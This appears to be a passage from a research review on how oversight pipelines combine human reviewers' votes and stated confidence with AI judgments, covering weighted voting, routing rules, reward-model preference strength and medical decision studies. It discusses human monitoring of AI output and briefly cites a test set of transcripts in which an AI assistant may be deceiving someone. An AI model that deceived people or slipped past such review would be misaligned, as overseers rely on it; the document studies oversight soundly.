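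Adding a third person and taking the answer of the most confident of the three raised accuracy to 71.9%. With three people, though, an equal vote could do as well or better. If each is right 67.4% of the time and they err independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, since some displays were harder for everyone, but the comparison shows how much information the rule may lose by ignoring two of the three votes.

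Koriat also had people judge pairs of lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and took the more confident of each person's two answers. On items that most people got right, this raised accuracy only from 81.2% to 82.5%. A person's two answers were much more alike than two people's answers (a correlation of 0.63 against 0.02), so the second answer added less information. On items that most people got wrong, taking the more confident of two people's answers lowered accuracy, as it did in Koriat's later experiments.

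### Weighted votes and real discussions

Confidence-weighted majority voting applies the log-odds formula to people's stated confidence. In *Group Decisions Based on Confidence Weighted Majority Voting*, Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2020) compared it with equally weighted votes and with real discussions, using seven groups of three students.

In each of 12 trials, the three students in a group each watched their own rapid sequence of red and blue disks. The same imaginary coin had produced all three sequences, and the students had to guess whether it was fair or produced red 60% of the time. Each student first gave an answer and a confidence rating alone, then the group discussed the evidence and agreed on an answer. An answer counted as right if it named the coin that was more likely given all three sequences.

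The groups that discussed their decisions were right 76.2% of the time, and so were confidence-weighted votes calculated from the students' separate answers. Equal votes were right 66.7% of the time. A company with reviewers like these could skip the discussion, which took between 30 seconds and about two minutes per decision, and lose no accuracy on average.

However, the experiment's design favored weighting. Meyen and colleagues set up half of the trials so that one student saw strong evidence for the right coin and the other two saw weaker evidence for the wrong one. If students had read their own evidence perfectly, weighted votes would have been right on every trial and equal votes on only half. An ordinary queue of AI answers would presumably contain fewer such cases, so a company should probably expect a gain smaller than 9.5 points.

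The students also saw different sequences, so their evidence was independent. Meyen and colleagues contrast them with radiologists who study the same x-ray, whose opinions all depend on that image's quality. People who review the same AI answer are more like the radiologists.

The students also judged their confidence well on this task. Their ratings closely followed the strength of the evidence, with an average correlation of 0.73. They said about 55% when the evidence supported 50%, and about 86% when it supported 90%. The programmers who reviewed AI-written assertions for Kaufman and colleagues showed no comparable link between confidence and evidence, and weighting their votes by confidence would have helped little.

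In their discussions, the groups gave confident members more influence, but less than the formula would. On a scale where 0 means equal votes and 1 means full log-odds weights, they averaged 0.67. Giving confident members less weight than the formula does may be a sensible precaution in groups where some people exaggerate their confidence. There were too few data to rule out full weighting, because a model with full weights fitted about as well after adjusting for its greater simplicity.

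### General practitioners

*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) reused data from two earlier studies of British general practitioners (GPs). In one, 260 GPs read written cases, typed a diagnosis for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 8. In the other, 30 GPs questioned actors who played patients, typed a diagnosis, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Some of the GPs used software that suggested diagnoses.

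Blanchard and colleagues then formed imaginary groups of three to nine GPs and compared several ways to choose a group diagnosis. The majority rule took the most common diagnosis, even if fewer than half the group gave it. The confidence rule took the most confident GP's diagnosis, and the seniority rule took the diagnosis of the GP with the most years of experience.

| | Written vignettes | Actor-patients |
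|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one GP without software | 63% | 48% |
| Confidence coefficient (95% interval) | 0.21 (0.05 to 0.38) | −0.01 (−0.24 to 0.21) |
| Experience coefficient (95% interval) | −0.01 (−0.04 to 0.01) | −0.03 (−0.07 to 0.01) |
| Majority rule, compared with one GP | Better, and more so in larger groups | Better, and more so in larger groups |
| Confidence rule, compared with one GP | Slightly better | No improvement |
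| Seniority rule, compared with one GP | Generally worse | Worse, especially in larger groups |

A confidence coefficient of 0.21 means that each extra point of confidence raised the odds of a right diagnosis by about 23%. For a GP with a 63% chance of being right, one more point would mean a 68% chance. Confidence was therefore informative, but the confidence rule produced only a small gain, and the majority rule did better in every condition of both studies. With three GPs and no software, the majority rule was roughly 69% accurate, about the same as one GP who had the software's suggestions from the start.

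The larger study, which used vignettes, found a modest link between confidence and accuracy, and the actor-patient study found no sign of one. This doesn't show that confidence stops predicting accuracy when doctors meet patients, because the actor-patient study had only 30 GPs and its interval runs up to 0.21, the estimate from the vignettes. The two coefficients are also per point on different scales, so they aren't directly comparable.

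Blanchard and colleagues also tried using the most common diagnosis among the three most confident GPs. On the vignettes, this beat a single GP but was slightly worse than letting the whole group vote, and it didn't help with the actor-patients. The study shows that a few confident people are a poor substitute for the whole group, but because neither version used the less confident GPs' votes, it doesn't show that weighting everyone's vote by confidence would also fail.

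The rating scale may have contributed to the poor results, because the confidence rule compared raw ratings from GPs who may have used the scale differently. Blanchard and colleagues suggest asking for probabilities instead.

The majority rule may also have looked unusually good because GPs could write any diagnosis, so those who were wrong often split their votes among several wrong diagnoses. When reviewers can say only "correct" or "faulty", everyone who is wrong votes for the same side. Even with free-text answers, the rule sometimes lowered accuracy. It helped on eight of the nine vignettes, but without software it made accuracy worse for five of the 12 actor-patients.

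### Novices and experts judging cell images

Hasan and Trueblood's *The Wisdom of the Confident Crowd in Medical Image Decision-making* gives a more direct comparison, because it tested both taking the most confident answer and weighting votes by confidence. In its three experiments, people decided whether a cell in an image was cancerous and rated their confidence from 50 to 100. The novices were undergraduates and the experts were medical professionals. Everyone judged each image twice. In the first and third experiments, the image was rotated the second time and the question changed from "Is this a blast?" to "Is this a non-blast?" In the second experiment, the image and question stayed the same.

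| Method | Novices, question reversed | Novices, question repeated | Experts, question reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's first answer | 66.5% | 67.0% | 73.0% |
| Two people, average accuracy | 66.7% | 66.5% | 72.4% |
| Two people, more confident answer | 70.0% | 70.0% | 78.5% |
| Seven people, equal votes | 77.6% | 78.7% | 86.2% |
| Seven people, weighted by stated confidence | 78.3% | 79.2% | 86.7% |
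| Seven people, log-odds weights | 79.4% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Confidence helped most in pairs, because disagreements would otherwise be settled by chance. Taking the surer person's answer added about three points for novices and six for experts. With seven people, equal votes could settle every disagreement, and log-odds weights added only about two points. Going from one person to seven with equal votes added 11 to 13 points, so the number of reviewers mattered far more than the weights.

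The result also depended on how confidence was converted into weights. Using the stated percentage as the weight gained less than one point over equal votes, probably because the weights differ too little between people. Someone who says 100% gets only twice the weight of someone who is guessing at 50%, whereas log-odds weights give the guess no weight.

Hasan and Trueblood also compared ways to use a person's two answers to the same image. With seven people, weighting both answers by confidence was the most accurate, at 81.8% and 81.0% for the two novice groups and 87.9% for the experts. Counting both equally gave 80.7%, 80.0% and 86.9%, and keeping only the more confident answer gave 80.2%, 79.3% and 85.5%. The less confident answer still contains some information, and discarding it lowers accuracy by more than selecting on confidence raises it.

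Classifying a cell is like reviewing AI work in that there are two possible verdicts and one is right. But a cell image contains no argument that could mislead every reviewer, and people can see all of it at a glance, whereas reviewers of a long AI answer may each check only part of it.

Juni and Eckstein, quoted in MindBlog's *The wisdom of crowds for visual search* (2017), had people search large images and found that averaging their confidence gave better group decisions than a simple majority vote. This happened when a minority knew more than the others and its members changed from one decision to the next. Fernandez explains in a university news release about the study that nobody is likely to look at every region of every image. One person may happen to see the target while the majority looks elsewhere.

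If only one of three reviewers opens the file that contains the bug, the other two will outvote that reviewer when votes count equally. Track records won't show which reviewer to trust this time, but high confidence might. A short note on what the reviewer found would help even more, since the others could then check it.

### Letting people skip

There is some theoretical evidence against asking for confidence at all. In *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, Li and Varshney (2017) analyzed a system that classifies objects by asking online workers several yes-or-no questions about each one. Workers could skip questions, and could report their confidence in the answers they gave. Li and Varshney found that letting workers skip questions helped, but confidence reports added nothing.

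This system lets workers skip questions and gives more weight to those who answer more, on the assumption that better workers can answer more questions. If answers are right 80% of the time on average, someone who answers one of three questions gets a weight of 1.25, and someone who answers all three gets 1.95. In simulations with three to 29 workers, this method clearly beat counting votes equally with no option to skip.

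The result relies on the assumptions that workers are honest, skip questions when they aren't confident, and can correctly judge which confidence level applies, and that the questions are independent and equally difficult. Li and Varshney also assume that people can use only about seven confidence levels, so their reports are always coarse. If workers could report their exact chance of being right, it would be best to weight each vote by the log-odds of that chance, so confidence would matter.

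Coarse reports can still be useful. The labels "sure" and "unsure" would be enough to settle the dispute between the 90% reviewer and the two 60% reviewers, if the company knew how often each kind of verdict was right. Li and Varshney's method can't benefit from this, because it gives all of a worker's answers the same weight and chooses the weights to maximize the average support for the correct class. It uses confidence only to estimate the crowd's average accuracy.

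Stated confidence was a poor way to estimate the crowd's accuracy. With four confidence levels, the system treated the highest as 87.5%, the midpoint between 75% and 100%, so its estimate stayed at 87.5% even when the workers were right more than 90% of the time. Test questions with known answers gave the best estimates overall. The finding is therefore only that confidence adds nothing when a pipeline uses it solely to estimate how accurate the crowd is.

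The option to skip is a two-level confidence report in which a skip gets no weight. It removes guesses that would otherwise count as full votes, and it spares reviewers from choosing a number. But it relies on reviewers to know when they are guessing, so it wouldn't have removed many of the errors in the code review experiments, where most people who missed a defect felt confident.

### Learning what a reviewer's confidence is worth

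A company that collects confidence levels has to decide how much each one should count, and the easy way is to set the weights by hand. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test of this with votes from an AI model, GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and gave a weight of 3 to "very confident", 2 to "moderately confident" and 1 to "uncertain". This worked better than counting the votes equally, and a numerical rating from 0 to 10 worked better still.

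Setting weights by hand implicitly assumes how accurate each confidence level is. Under the log-odds formula, weights of 1 for "uncertain", 2 for "moderately confident" and 3 for "very confident" would be right if, for example, those answers were correct 60%, 69% and 77% of the time. Those figures might suit one group and be badly wrong for another, so the researchers advise testing the weights on the intended task first.

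Oyama and colleagues proposed learning the weights from data, separately for each person if possible. In one of their tasks, workers' average confidence correlated with their accuracy (0.455), but many individuals were far too confident or far too cautious. Their model therefore estimates how often each worker says "sure" when right and how often when wrong.

Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. She says "sure" on 80% of her right verdicts and 40% of her wrong ones. She is twice as likely to say "sure" when she is right, so a "sure" doubles the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%. She says "unsure" on 20% of her right verdicts and 60% of her wrong ones, so an "unsure" cuts the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Weighting each vote by the natural log of these odds gives her "sure" votes a weight of 1.79 and her "unsure" votes a weight of 0.

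A colleague with the same accuracy says "sure" on 90% of his verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. Each of his votes gets a weight of 1.10, so he can't gain influence by saying "sure" every time.

The method extends a 1979 technique by Dawid and Skene and doesn't need known answers. It first estimates the true answers from the votes. Then it treats those estimates as probably correct and calculates how accurate each worker is and how they tend to report confidence. It uses these results to improve the estimates, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much.

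Oyama and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, 100 workers each identified the birds in ten photographs, choosing between two names for each. With five or ten workers per photograph, the two models that used confidence were more accurate than both equal voting and the Dawid–Skene method without confidence. With 50 workers, all the methods did about equally well.

The second task had 120 yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. Counting votes equally did as well as the confidence models with ten workers per question, but worse with an average of five. The best confidence model assumed that all workers used confidence in the same way. On the bird photographs with five workers, where people's average confidence varied more, a model that learned each worker's habits separately did better. A company that has few verdicts from each reviewer may therefore do best to start by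 assuming that all reviewers use confidence in the same way, and estimate individual habits later.

These gains, like those in the cell image study, come from having only a few votes per item. That is the setting that matters for most oversight pipelines, which can't assign 50 people to each item. The review *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) gives another reason to learn individual habits. It cites several studies in which annotators' confidence was usually reliable, along with evidence that unskilled annotators overestimate themselves.

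Weighting votes by confidence is weak when there are no known answers to check it against. Baba, in *Statistical Quality Control for Human Computation and Crowdsourcing*, warns that methods like Dawid and Skene's often fail when most workers are wrong, because they treat people who agree with the majority as reliable. If such a method also used confidence, the same mistake would lead it to treat confidence in wrong verdicts as a sign of accuracy. Items with known answers guard against this, as long as they include some that most reviewers get wrong.

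### Strength of preference in reward models

Developers already use something that resembles confidence weighting when they train reward models. A reward model scores an AI's responses, and developers use the scores to train other models. It learns from raters who compare two responses and choose the better one. In the standard Bradley–Terry approach, the difference between the two scores is the log-odds that a rater will prefer the first response. A difference of 2.20 means a 90% chance.

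Many raters also say how much better their choice is, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to use this:

- The margin method, which Meta tried for Llama 2, asks for a bigger gap between the scores when the preference is stronger.
- The scaled method, from the HelpSteer2 dataset, makes a strong preference count three times as much as a slight one in training.
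- The soft-label method turns the rating into a probability, for example 95% for the strongest preference and 65% for the weakest.

The scaled method is closest to a weighted vote, and its numbers are as arbitrary as any hand-set weights. One comparison method in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses weights of 10, 3 and 1 for a similar set of levels.

Afsharrad and colleagues replaced these fixed numbers with learned ones. Their model divides the range of possible score differences at cut-off points, and the interval between two neighboring cut-offs corresponds to one label, such as "slightly better". Training adjusts the cut-offs together with the scores, so the data determine how large a difference each label means.

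They compared this method with the three older ones, using three small language models and two sets of human ratings. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better response, the main version of their method had the highest average in three of the six combinations of model and ratings, the scaled method in two, and soft labels in one. On a second test, RM-Bench, the new method scored highest in four of the six. Learning the cut-offs is a reasonable default, but these results don't show that it always beats fixed weights that happen to be well chosen.

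For a pipeline, it matters more whether using preference strength beats ignoring it. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and the HelpSteer2 ratings. The standard method, which ignores preference strength, made 433 errors on RewardBench, and theirs made 282, or 35% fewer. They also report that the average error was 87% smaller, measured by how far the worse response outscored the better one. Part of that drop may reflect smaller scores overall, because their training method penalizes large cut-offs, which tends to keep scores small.

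The learned cut-offs also worked well for raters who used the scale differently. Shifting the labels by one level left the RewardBench average between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Learning the cut-offs is similar to recalibrating a reviewer who is always overconfident by the same amount.

Still, strength of preference differs from confidence in being right. A rater may be certain that one response is slightly better because the two differ only by a spelling mistake. Another may think one legal summary is far better than the other but be unable to check whether its citations are real. The scaled method would give the first judgment little weight and the second a lot, while confidence weighting would do the opposite.

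A rating scale can mix how much better one response is with how sure the rater is. In the framework of Afsharrad and colleagues, the middle label covers both pairs that seem about equally good and pairs where the rater doesn't know which response is better. A company that wants to act on both kinds of information should ask raters separately how much better the chosen response is and how likely that choice is to be right.

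## Should confidence decide whether the human's or the AI's answer stands?

When a human and an AI give different verdicts on the same item, a pipeline needs a rule for choosing between them. Using the AI's confidence to choose raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points in one large study and by 0.3 in another. In the second study, also using people's confidence produced one more correct answer out of 952.

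### Three ways to route

The simplest rule uses only the AI's confidence. The pipeline keeps the AI's verdict when that confidence reaches a threshold and asks people about everything else. People then review only a fraction of the items, and the effect on overall accuracy is easy to calculate:

gain = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items).

Suppose an AI grader sends 20% of its items to people, who get 70% of them right, while the grader would have got 60% of the same items right. Sending them to people raises overall accuracy by 2 points. The gain doesn't depend on how people would have done on the other 80%, so routing can help even when the AI is more accurate on average.

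Under the second rule, the human's answer stands only if the human's confidence is above one threshold and the AI's is below another. If the AI threshold is the same as in the first rule, the only difference is that the AI's answer now stands when both are unsure. That helps only if the AI is right more often than people on those items.

The third rule compares the human's confidence with the AI's and keeps the more confident verdict. This is the maximum-confidence rule with an AI as one of the two judges. The two confidence ratings must be on a common scale, so recalibration has to come first. This rule also takes the most human work, because a person has to answer every item. Under the second rule, people answer only the items on which the AI's confidence is low.

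### Routing on the AI's confidence alone

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested the first rule on fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Trained fact-checkers supplied the reference labels. The AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence and rated each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common rating. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that gave that rating.

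The human raters were 475 people recruited online, who supplied about 5.5 ratings per sentence.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| Majority of people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| Majority of people where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, AI elsewhere | 89.3% |
| The same rule, with people who saw the AI's search evidence | 91.3% |

The rule sent 280 sentences, or 14.6% of the total, to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. This raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points over the AI alone (14.6% of the 10.8-point difference), or about 30 sentences. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which somewhat inflates the result. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%.

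The last row of the table comes from another round, in which people saw the AI's search results and quotations but not its reasoning or rating. Their majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Part of this improvement may be due to practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Routing to their majority gave 90.3% accuracy, and the search evidence no longer helped. A threshold that suits beginners will probably send too few items to the same people a few months later.

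The raters also stated their confidence on a four-point scale, but Jain and colleagues didn't use these ratings in their analysis. By a rough calculation, using them to choose between the human's and the AI's verdicts would have added less than another 2.5 points to overall accuracy. People were wrong on about 80 of the 280 sentences. If the AI's errors on these sentences were independent of theirs, it was right on about 49 of the 80, and always choosing the correct verdict when the two disagreed would have added the full 2.5 points.

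### Adding people's confidence

The nine-source study by Xu and colleagues is the most direct test of whether human confidence improves routing. They dropped one source because the AI got nearly everything in it right. Of the remaining items, they used 634 to recalibrate both kinds of confidence and set the thresholds, and tested the rules on the other 952. The human answer was the majority answer of up to three people, and the AI answer was the most common of 20 responses from GPT-5-mini.

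The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test items and people on 49.9%. Routing on the AI's confidence gave 69.2% accuracy. The two-threshold rule gave 69.3%, as did a mixed rule that kept the AI's answer if its confidence reached a threshold or exceeded the human's.

The AI alone answered 656 items correctly. Routing on the AI's confidence raised that to 659, and adding human confidence raised it to 660. The gain of three came from FACTS Search, a set of questions that require looking things up, and the gain of one came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the researchers used each person's own answer and confidence instead of the majority's, the AI alone scored 69.1%, routing on its confidence scored 69.2%, and adding human confidence scored 68.8%, slightly worse than the AI alone.

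Routing could add little because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Even perfect routing would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The rules also left at least 93% of items with the AI, which was so much more accurate than these participants that their answers were seldom more likely to be right.

Human confidence should matter more on the items where the AI is unsure. Xu and colleagues looked separately at 122 test items on which the AI's confidence was among the lowest for each source. The AI was right on 46 of them, people on 43, and at least one of the two on 65, so both were right on 24 and both wrong on 57. The choice between them mattered only on the other 41, of which the AI got 22 right and people 19.

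| Rule | Right out of 122 | Right out of the 41 where the choice mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Always the human answer | 43 (35.2%) | 19 |
| Always the AI's answer | 46 (37.7%) | 22 |
| AI confidence only | 49 (40.2%) | 25 |
| Two thresholds, using both | 44 (36.1%) | 20 |
| Mixed rule, using both | 51 (41.8%) | 27 |
| Perfect choice | 65 (53.3%) | 41 |

Of the two rules that used human confidence, one did better than routing on the AI's confidence alone and the other did worse. Tossing a coin for each of the 41 items would get 20 or 21 right on average, and 27 or more about 3% of the time, so the mixed rule may have used some real information. But it was also the best of several rules. In an analysis of individual responses, the routed answers were significantly more accurate than the AI's. However, the raw gaps for these three rules were under two points, and no difference was significant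 when the researchers used majority answers.

The two-threshold rule lost its five items on the 17 transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving someone, the study's closest match to oversight. It got 9 right, the same as always using the human answer, while the AI got 14. The researchers had at most 13 such transcripts for setting the thresholds on these items. A company that fits a two-threshold rule to so few examples could easily do as badly, because it has two thresholds to get wrong instead of one.

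These results are too uncertain to rule out a useful gain. Xu and colleagues estimate that the study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.4 points over the AI alone, barely higher than its chance of finding an improvement where none existed. Detecting the even smaller difference between routing with and without human confidence would take a far larger study.

The participants' confidence also gave the rules little useful information. Its Brier score was slightly worse than that of a constant 50% before recalibration, and only modestly better afterwards. Some of that improvement over the constant probably reflects the mix of very easy and very hard sources, which would not help the router. The researchers had already set a separate threshold for each source (combining the three deception sets), so human confidence could help only by separating right answers from wrong ones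 within a source.

Different reviewers or a different AI could change the result in either direction. The participants were lay people with about ten minutes per question, and experts would correctly answer more of the questions that the AI gets wrong. The participants could also consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have made their errors more like GPT-5-mini's. But GPT-5-mini is a small and now dated model, and a stronger one would leave people fewer errors to correct.

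Showing people the AI's suggestions didn't solve the problem. In another part of the study, participants saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to the low-confidence items, with short explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on items the AI had got right, but only from 19.3% to 24.6% on items it had got wrong, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Routing gains nothing when people agree with the AI, so the suggestions mostly raised accuracy on items where the final result couldn't improve.

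### Answering when you feel you know

People also route by confidence informally, answering a question themselves when they feel they know the answer and otherwise accepting what the AI says. This habit may explain part of an encouraging early result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. The result seemed to suggest that ordinary people could question a model and catch its mistakes.

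Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on exam-style questions of fact, participants sent the model an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.61 and 5.80. This pattern makes more sense if participants did well mainly by answering what they knew and quickly deferring to the model on the rest. If they had been succeeding by cross-examining the model, longer conversations should have helped.

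The evidence for this is indirect, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more errors, whatever strategy people used. The same experiment included questions about long stories, which participants didn't have time to read in full. They could seldom have known the answers in advance, and for these questions the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Yet people with the model beat the model alone on the stories, so some other kind of teamwork must have helped.

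A calculation shows how the strategy can work and why its benefit shrinks. Suppose a person feels sure about 30% of the questions and gets 95% of those right. They defer to the AI on the rest, and the AI is equally accurate on both groups of questions.

| AI's accuracy | Accuracy of person and AI together | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 77.5% | 7.5 points |
| 90% | 91.5% | 1.5 points |
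| 97% | 96.4% | −0.6 points |

The person's knowledge and confidence are the same in every row. As the AI improves, it correctly answers more of the questions the person can answer, leaving fewer errors for the person to correct, and eventually the person's rare mistakes outnumber their corrections. The strategy also provides no check on the AI where the person doesn't know the answer. In the first row, the person accepts 21 wrong answers in every 100 questions.

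In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people knew too little for the strategy to work. The researchers gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, along with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The model was right on 75% of the questions when asked directly. Before consulting it, people were right on 55% of the questions, and on 60% of those where they said they were doing more than guessing, so even then they would have done better to defer to the model. After chatting with the model, they were right 71% of the time, significantly worse than the model alone.

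### Combining the two answers

A pipeline can also combine both judgments in a confidence-weighted vote, which uses the same information as direct comparison. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reports gains from this approach on a test of predicting neuroscience results. Each of the 100 test items paired a published abstract with a version in which GPT-4 had changed the findings, and the task was to pick the original. The study used 503 judgments from 171 neuroscience experts, who rated their confidence on a slider from 1 to 100.

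The AI judges were three versions of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and each model chose the version it scored as more probable. The gap between the two scores served as the model's confidence.

The method turns each judgment into a number. Its size is the judge's confidence, and its sign is positive for the first version and negative for the second. The method then multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

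evidence = *b*₀ + *b*ₕ × human's signed confidence + *b*ₘ × model's signed confidence.

The probability that the first version is the original is 1/(1 + e^(−evidence)). The researchers learned the weights from 99 of the items, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for every item. A judge's weight is large if their confidence reliably indicates the right answer and near zero if it is uninformative.

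For example, suppose *b*₀ is zero and *b*ₕ is 0.02. An expert picks the first version with a confidence of 80, which contributes 1.6, and the model picks the second, which contributes −1.0. The total of 0.6 gives the first version a 65% chance, so the expert's answer stands. If the expert's confidence were only 30, it would contribute 0.6. The total would then be −0.4, giving the first version a 40% chance, and the model's answer would stand.

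With one human, one AI and two options, this method picks the same winner as a direct comparison of rescaled confidence, apart from any effect of *b*₀. Its advantages are that it learns the scales from data, produces a probability, and works with more than two judges.

The three models can form seven teams, counting each model alone as a team. Adding a human expert improved all seven, even though the models were slightly more accurate than the experts on average. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to two conditions. First, both people and models were more accurate when they were more confident. The researchers call this calibration, but it is a sign of resolution. Second, people and models found different items difficult, while the models tended to find the same items difficult.

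These results support relying on human confidence more than those of Xu and colleagues do, and the two conditions help explain why. The neuroscience experts were nearly as accurate as the models, while the lay participants were 19 points less accurate than GPT-5-mini. The neuroscience test also used only one kind of question, so giving each judge a single weight was reasonable. Yáñez and colleagues chose items and models to keep the gap between people and AI small. They warn that the benefit may shrink as language models improve, because a model that made no errors would gain nothing from human help.

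However, the study doesn't isolate the value of the experts' confidence. Every team that included an expert used the expert's confidence rating, and the researchers report no version that used the expert's verdict without it. Some or all of the gain could therefore have come from the verdicts. The seven improvements also rely on the same 503 human judgments, so they are much weaker evidence than seven separate experiments would be.

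### What combining and delegating require

In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) ask what a person and an AI must know for either approach to work. They start from the fact that people can be calibrated in more or less detail. If 30% of a batch of AI answers are faulty, a reviewer who gives every answer a 30% chance of being faulty is calibrated for the batch as a whole. But the true rate might be 10% for short factual answers and 50% for proofs, and a reviewer who uses those rates is calibrated in finer detail.

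They prove that when a system combines an AI's probabilities with a person's bare verdict, the result can keep the detail in the AI's judgment but generally loses some of the person's. For example, suppose a reviewer, but not the AI, can distinguish two equally common kinds of answer, one with a 60% chance of being faulty and the other with a 95% chance. Under the paper's model of human judgment, the reviewer calls the first kind faulty 60% of the time and the second kind 95% of the time. The pipeline receives only the verdict "faulty", so the best it can do is give both kinds the same probability, about 81%, which is far too high for the first kind and too low for the second.

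The theory assumes that people give no confidence ratings, because they tend to calibrate them poorly. If this reviewer could reliably say "60%" and "95%", the pipeline could distinguish the two kinds of answer. Stated confidence could therefore help in principle, though ratings as uninformative as those of Kaufman and colleagues' programmers would add very little.

A stronger AI can also make a combined probability less trustworthy. One common method multiplies the evidence from the AI and the person as if their errors were independent. If the AI gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct, and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time agrees, the method gives odds of 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, or about 97%. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that this method's combined probability becomes more miscalibrated as the AI approaches the best possible predictor. A very good AI has probably already accounted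 for what the reviewer noticed, so the method counts the same evidence twice.

Delegating an item to one party avoids this problem, because the chosen verdict passes through unchanged. The best rule sends an item to the person whenever the person's chance of being right exceeds the probability the AI gives to its most likely answer. But whoever or whatever routes the items must estimate the person's chance on each one, in enough detail to show where each party is better. The more expert the person, the more detail the router needs. A router that could identify exactly who was right on every item could almost answer the items itself, which would make the team unnecessary.

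The task becomes impossible when the reviewer uses information that the router doesn't have. Suppose an AI has written two answers about a company's billing system, and the router rates them as equally doubtful. The reviewer helped to build part of that system and can see that the first answer is wrong, but knows nothing about the part described in the second. A router that relies on the AI's confidence has to treat the two answers alike. If it first asked for the reviewer's confidence, it could use a high rating on the first answer and a low rating on the second to decide when to accept the reviewer's verdict.

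In Xu and colleagues' study, people had one advantage over the AI, and it produced most of the small gain on the full test set. On FACTS Search, they could search the web, while GPT-5-mini had to answer from memory. Every FACTS question that people got right and the AI got wrong was a simple one that a direct search could answer. But people had this advantage across the whole source, so routing on the AI's confidence could use it without asking people how sure they were. Stated confidence is more useful when a reviewer's advantage varies from item to item, as it does for the person who built half of the billing system.

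## How well can a pipeline do without stated confidence?

Ignoring stated confidence saves work, since reviewers have one fewer question to answer and the company doesn't have to recalibrate their replies. Counting votes equally also prevents reviewers from gaining influence by sounding sure. If a pipeline instead turns raw confidence into log-odds weights, a reviewer who always says 95% gets about seven times the influence of a colleague who says 60%. The reviewer gets that weight whether they are bluffing, honestly overconfident or a real expert.

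Without stated confidence ratings, the company loses any information they would have provided, but it still has the reviewers' votes, their past results and logs of how they worked. It could also ask the reviewers a different question.

### Counting votes

Simple counting can work well even when everyone looks at the same evidence. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, used 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. In a test, each radiologist had decided independently whether to recall the woman for further examination, and the researchers knew which women had cancer. They drew random groups of up to 15 radiologists and compared three rules:

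- The majority rule recalls the woman if more than half of the group votes to.
- The quorum rule recalls her if the share of votes reaches a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on half of the mammograms and tested it on the other half.
- The weighted quorum rule also gives each radiologist a log-odds weight, based on their accuracy on the first half.

All three rules caught more cancers than a single radiologist and raised fewer false alarms. They also beat the best radiologist in the group. The gains leveled off at about nine readers, but five were enough for a large improvement:

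| Who decides | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer recalled |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Five, with a quorum set to catch more cancers | 86.1% | About the same |
| Five, with a quorum set to reduce false alarms | About the same | 22.6% |

The weighted quorum was slightly more accurate overall than the plain quorum, which beat the majority rule. In the main comparison, Wolf and colleagues set the quorum halfway between the two recall rates for single radiologists. That is about 55% on average, close to a simple majority, so the rules could not differ much.

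The number of votes needed to reject matters more when reviewers miss many faults. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment rejected 49% of incorrect assertions and 26% of correct ones. Suppose nine such programmers voted independently, and all assertions were equally hard. A majority would reject 48% of the incorrect assertions, slightly fewer than one programmer would, and 6% of the correct ones. If four votes were enough to reject, the group would reject 73% of the incorrect assertions and 19% of the correct ones, both better than one programmer. But only 10% of programmers rejected one of the incorrect assertions. Because they rejected correct assertions more often than that, a group would too, however many votes it required.

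*The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli et al., 2025) works out when no other way of using the votes could beat a majority. Suppose three reviewers each misjudge 20% of faulty answers and 20% of correct ones. If they vote two to one for "faulty", two opposing votes cancel out and the third multiplies the odds that the answer is faulty by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If half of all answers are faulty, that majority is right 80% of the time. If only 10% are faulty, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9, so the answer has only a 31% chance of being faulty and the majority is probably wrong.

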